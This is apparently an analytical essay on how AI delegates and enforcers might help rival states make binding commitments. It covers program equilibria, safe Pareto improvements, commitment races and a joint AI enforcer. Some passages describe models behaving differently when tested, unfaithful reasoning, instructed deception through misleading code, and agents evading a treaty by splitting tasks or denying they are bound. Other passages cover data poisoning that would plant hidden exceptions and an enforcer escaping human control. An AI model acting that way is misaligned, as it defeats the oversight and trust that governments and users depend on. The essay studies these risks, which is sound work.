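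Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and their written reasoning does not always show how they reached an answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law. But when they pressed the models on how they had reached their own answers, they found that the models had drawn on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. At an international law competition in 2025, AI-written arguments received average to superior scores, but judges found the legal analysis weak. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are probably too brittle and unreliable for this work.

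A state could also divide a forbidden operation among many agents, with one mapping a network, another writing code and a third delivering it. Each could conclude that its own part was legal. An agent might also argue that the treaty binds only states and so doesn't apply to it. The parties could close this second loophole by naming the systems the treaty covers and making each state responsible for any AI under its control.

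Treaty-following AI works best where a breach would be obvious. In the worked example, B needs at least a third of the pie every year. If A's agents transferred that share automatically, B would notice a missed transfer at once. But A could still replace the agents, or order people to take the share back. Treaty-following AI resembles a foreclosure guarantee only if A cannot manage without the AI. More realistically, it would stop henchmen from breaking promises that their governments meant to keep.

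### Delegates that can read each other's code

Two governments could let AI systems make decisions for them and allow each system to inspect the other before acting. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Here, cooperating might mean leaving a rival's data centres alone, and defecting might mean sabotaging them.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
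| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. His solution was a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*).

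If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A can get at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program alone, so cooperation is stable. This is called a *program equilibrium*. Because the response to cheating is already in the code, neither player needs a court or a reputation to enforce cooperation.

The rule is fragile, since one extra space in otherwise identical code would make both programs defect. Later researchers designed programs that search for a mathematical proof instead. One cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

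Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. Suppose there were a proof that they cooperate. Both copies would find it and cooperate, so the conclusion would be true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof that the copies cooperate therefore exists, and both find it.

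What a program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues paired a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that the suspicious program always defects and the trusting one always cooperates, so in the game above the suspicious program gets 5 and the trusting one gets 0. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so they must take opposite actions. The suspicious program never cooperates with one that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. A government choosing a delegate would therefore have good reason to pick the suspicious kind.

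Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. When Duclaux and colleagues compared eight programs, they found some equilibria in which both players always cooperate, others in which both always defect, and one in which both cooperate about 61 percent of the time. In further experiments, where programs received only partial information about each other, more information led to more cooperation.

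### Can AI systems read each other well enough?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and still 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that acted partly at random.

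In another experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. They rewrote these programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some copies had instructions to deceive, for instance by writing misleading code, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

These results are mildly encouraging, and newer models may read code better. But the programs were short and written in an ordinary programming language. The behaviour of an advanced AI system depends on an enormous number of weights, and nobody can yet read them and reliably predict what the system will do.

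States could partly avoid this difficulty by putting a short, readable program in charge of one important thing, such as a payment or the key to a group of chips. An advanced AI could negotiate the terms, and the program would carry them out. Both sides would still need proof that the program controlled the payment or the chips, and that nobody could replace the program after the inspection.

The accuracy they need depends on what a successful cheat would gain. In the game above, a cheat gets 1 if the other side recognises its program and 5 if not, so cheating is worthwhile only if it goes undetected more than half the time. If successful cheating brought dominance worth 50, it would be worthwhile with just over a 4 percent chance of escaping detection. Reading code may therefore be accurate enough for everyday promises but not for the most important one, where cheating could bring dominance.

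### Settling clashes more cheaply

AI delegates could still fail to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for ways to make such failures less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe* if the parties can know this without predicting how their delegates will bargain.

Suppose American and Chinese AI delegates negotiate over who may place sensors in a stretch of sea. In 20 percent of such disputes neither side gives way, and each country loses 10 units in the clash that follows. Each country's expected loss is therefore 2 units per dispute.

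The governments could tell their delegates to bargain exactly as before, but have both countries respond to a clash by withdrawing their equipment from the area for a month. Each country would then lose 1 in a clash, which is less than before, and the expected loss would fall to 0.2. The terms each country gets when the delegates agree would stay the same, so countries with weak negotiators and countries with strong ones would both benefit.

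This works only if the delegates treat a clash as though it still caused a loss of 10. Otherwise they might concede less because a clash would do less harm. If the substitute caused a loss of 4 and the delegates then clashed 60 percent of the time, the expected loss would be 2.4, more than before. Even if the total loss fell, one country might do worse because the other's delegate had started to demand more. To prevent this, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the governments change which options their delegates consider and how the delegates value the outcomes.

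*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) spells out the kind of assumptions behind such results. Two of these assumptions are that delegates rule out any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they behave the same way in games with the same structure. The second may not hold for current language models. In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently once it knew when the game would end.

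Each government also has to know that the other has given its delegate the new instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that a rival can check afterwards from what happened. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If a country promised not to lay mines and then laid them, the mines would reveal the breach. Checking afterwards may be enough for recurring disputes, but not when a single breach decides the outcome.

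Finally, both countries have to accept the result. Withdrawing for a month replaces a battle only if neither sends its fleet in anyway.

Treaty designers face a related difficulty when they choose the rules under which other parties' AI agents will bargain. Each set of rules may allow several stable ways to behave, and nobody knows which one the agents will settle on. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) look for ways to tell that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how the agents will behave.

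Making conflict less destructive does not solve the commitment problem. In the worked example, a war now leaves A and B with 4 each. If their delegates simulated the war and divided the pie according to the result, each could expect 5, because nothing would be destroyed. But if B won the simulation, A would be strong enough by next year to reverse the result in a real war. Powell raised the same objection to tossing a coin for the prize.

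### Racing to commit first

The ability to make binding promises can itself cause conflict. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. One can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls the same danger among AI systems a *commitment race*. Each system has a reason to commit before the other does, which means committing before it has learned much about the other.

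Suppose that A's and B's delegates can each make an irreversible demand for 60 percent of a disputed resource, and that each needs an hour to verify what the other has done. If each commits at a random time during a ten-hour negotiation, they have a 19 percent chance of committing within an hour of each other and making demands that total 120 percent. If both hurry to commit in the first two hours, the chance rises to 75 percent. Faster verification would reduce the danger, while a more valuable resource would increase it by encouraging both to hurry.

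Torges, who builds on a 2019 research agenda by Jesse Clifton, warns that developers might lock in their systems' bargaining positions this way, deliberately or by accident. More intelligent systems might not be able to repair the damage later. To replace two incompatible ideas of fairness, they would have to agree on a third, and any choice would favour one side. They would then have to bargain over how to choose, which would raise the same problem again.

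Conditional promises are one way to avoid incompatible demands. A delegate could commit to accept an equal division if the other delegate makes the same commitment, and otherwise remain free to negotiate. A less destructive way to settle clashes would also reduce the harm when demands are incompatible.

Developers could also make their systems compatible before releasing them. Torges suggests common instructions for the people who train AI to bargain, or an agreed procedure for very important negotiations. Developers could let their systems play against each other during training, or test each new system in isolation against existing ones. He admits these tests could make the race worse, because later systems would have to adapt to whichever came first.

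Torges expects an agreement on compatible AI systems to be largely self-enforcing, because a developer that abandoned it would also suffer from the resulting clashes. That is true as long as both sides prefer any settlement to a fight, but the agreement would not restrain a state that expected to win.

Being able to prove intentions also makes threats more believable. Today a government can often treat an extreme demand as a bluff. If a rival's AI could prove that the rival would attack unless the government gave way, the government would have to take the threat seriously, and more states would want to make such threats.

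A treaty could allow delegates to prove promises of restraint but forbid them to prove threats. The two are not always easy to distinguish, since one side may see a refusal to accept less than half as a threat while the other sees it as protection against exploitation. Nuclear deterrence also depends on a threat, and neither AI power would want to make its threat to retaliate less believable.

### A joint AI that judges or enforces

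States could build one AI system together instead of making two systems compatible. Torges argues that this would avoid bargaining between AI systems, and that such an agreement would be harder to abandon. It would also be harder to set up. He knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem, since they usually prefer common standards, and he thinks competing national projects may be especially reluctant to merge.

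Even without weapons, a joint system could be useful for examining secrets that neither government wanted to show the other. If A claimed that a hidden weapon entitled it to a larger share, B could agree in advance to grant that share if the system confirmed the claim. The system would report only its conclusion and then erase the evidence. This could ease the problem of hidden strength, which Japan faced in 1904. But B would learn from the request for a check that A had something to hide, and both sides would have to trust the system completely.

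The most ambitious proposal would give a joint AI enough military power to enforce a settlement. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. The American states accepted a common enforcer when they formed a federal government, and members of the European Union have given up some sovereignty in exchange for enforceable rules. Rival great powers have never trusted a world institution with that much force. Supporters of an AI enforcer argue that it could follow fixed rules indefinitely, with no elections or successors to change its aims.

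In the worked example, an enforcer could guarantee an equal split every year, which would be worth 5 to each side, compared with 4 from war. B would still prefer peace if it thought the enforcer might fail for good and let A take everything, as long as it put the chance of this at no more than about 2.8 percent in each later year. If war would reduce B's payoff by 0.3 of the pie each year instead of 0.1, B would tolerate a risk of nearly 17 percent. Nuclear powers, which would lose far more by fighting, might accept an even less reliable enforcer.

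Supporters expect leaders to become more willing to let AI negotiate for them over time, because armed forces will already rely on it. The systems that leaders trust to run their forces could also negotiate a settlement and explain why it was better than war. However, a leader who relied on the same AI to draft a deal and to judge it would have no independent check on the draft or the judgment.

### Could states trust the enforcer?

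Both governments could inspect the enforcer's weights and still not know how it would behave. Supporters reply that the deal only has to look better than the alternatives, such as war or being hopelessly outgunned within months. They also expect advanced AI systems to have better ways to check each other than people do, such as training the enforcer together and holding its weights in joint custody. These methods might work, but nobody has demonstrated them on a system nearly this powerful.

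One side might secretly sabotage the enforcer during training. A few altered examples could teach it to ignore American or Chinese violations in certain circumstances. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which attacks on training data worked regardless of the dataset's size, and larger models were more vulnerable. Each government could inspect all the data and test the trained enforcer separately, but it would also have to trust its inspection tools. If either later discovered sabotage, it might conclude that the other had been preparing for war.

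The two sides would also have to agree on the enforcer's rules. Supporters argue that even states with completely opposed goals should prefer a lottery weighted by their strength to a destructive war. The exception is a state that counts its rival's suffering as a gain. The argument also assumes that the states agree on how strong each of them is, but they often fight because they disagree about this.

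Getting from today's armed forces to a common enforcer may be the hardest part. If the United States and China kept their nuclear weapons, the enforcer could not safely force either to do anything. If they gave them up, they would have to settle who disarmed first, a dispute that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. They could disarm in small, matched steps, but AI might shift the balance of power before they finished. A state that expected to lose the race without a deal might also attack during the negotiations.

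The enforcer could also escape human control. Losing control would matter more here than anywhere else, because the enforcer would have weapons and instructions to resist any one government that tried to stop it.

### Deals that outlast the people who made them

An enforcer would protect whatever settlement the powerful had made, fair or not. If the AI systems negotiating it were loyal to individual leaders instead of the leaders' countries, two leaders could divide the world between them and use the enforcer to keep themselves in power. Smaller states, and most people in the United States and China, would have little say.

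Bad treaties usually end when a government falls or a country becomes strong enough to refuse them, but this one might not. Supporters themselves expect small agreements to grow quickly into permanent ones, because states that have found an acceptable settlement will want to protect it from challenge.

The parties could limit the enforcer to military matters and keep it out of politics and culture. They could also require a public vote on its rules, or let later governments amend them. But any procedure for changing the rules could let a rising power escape its commitments, which is the risk B needs protection from.

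A fixed term would be a compromise. Governments could first let a joint system control something limited, such as a shared stock of chips, under published rules that expired after ten years. This would protect B much less than a permanent enforcer would, but a mistake in the rules would not last forever.
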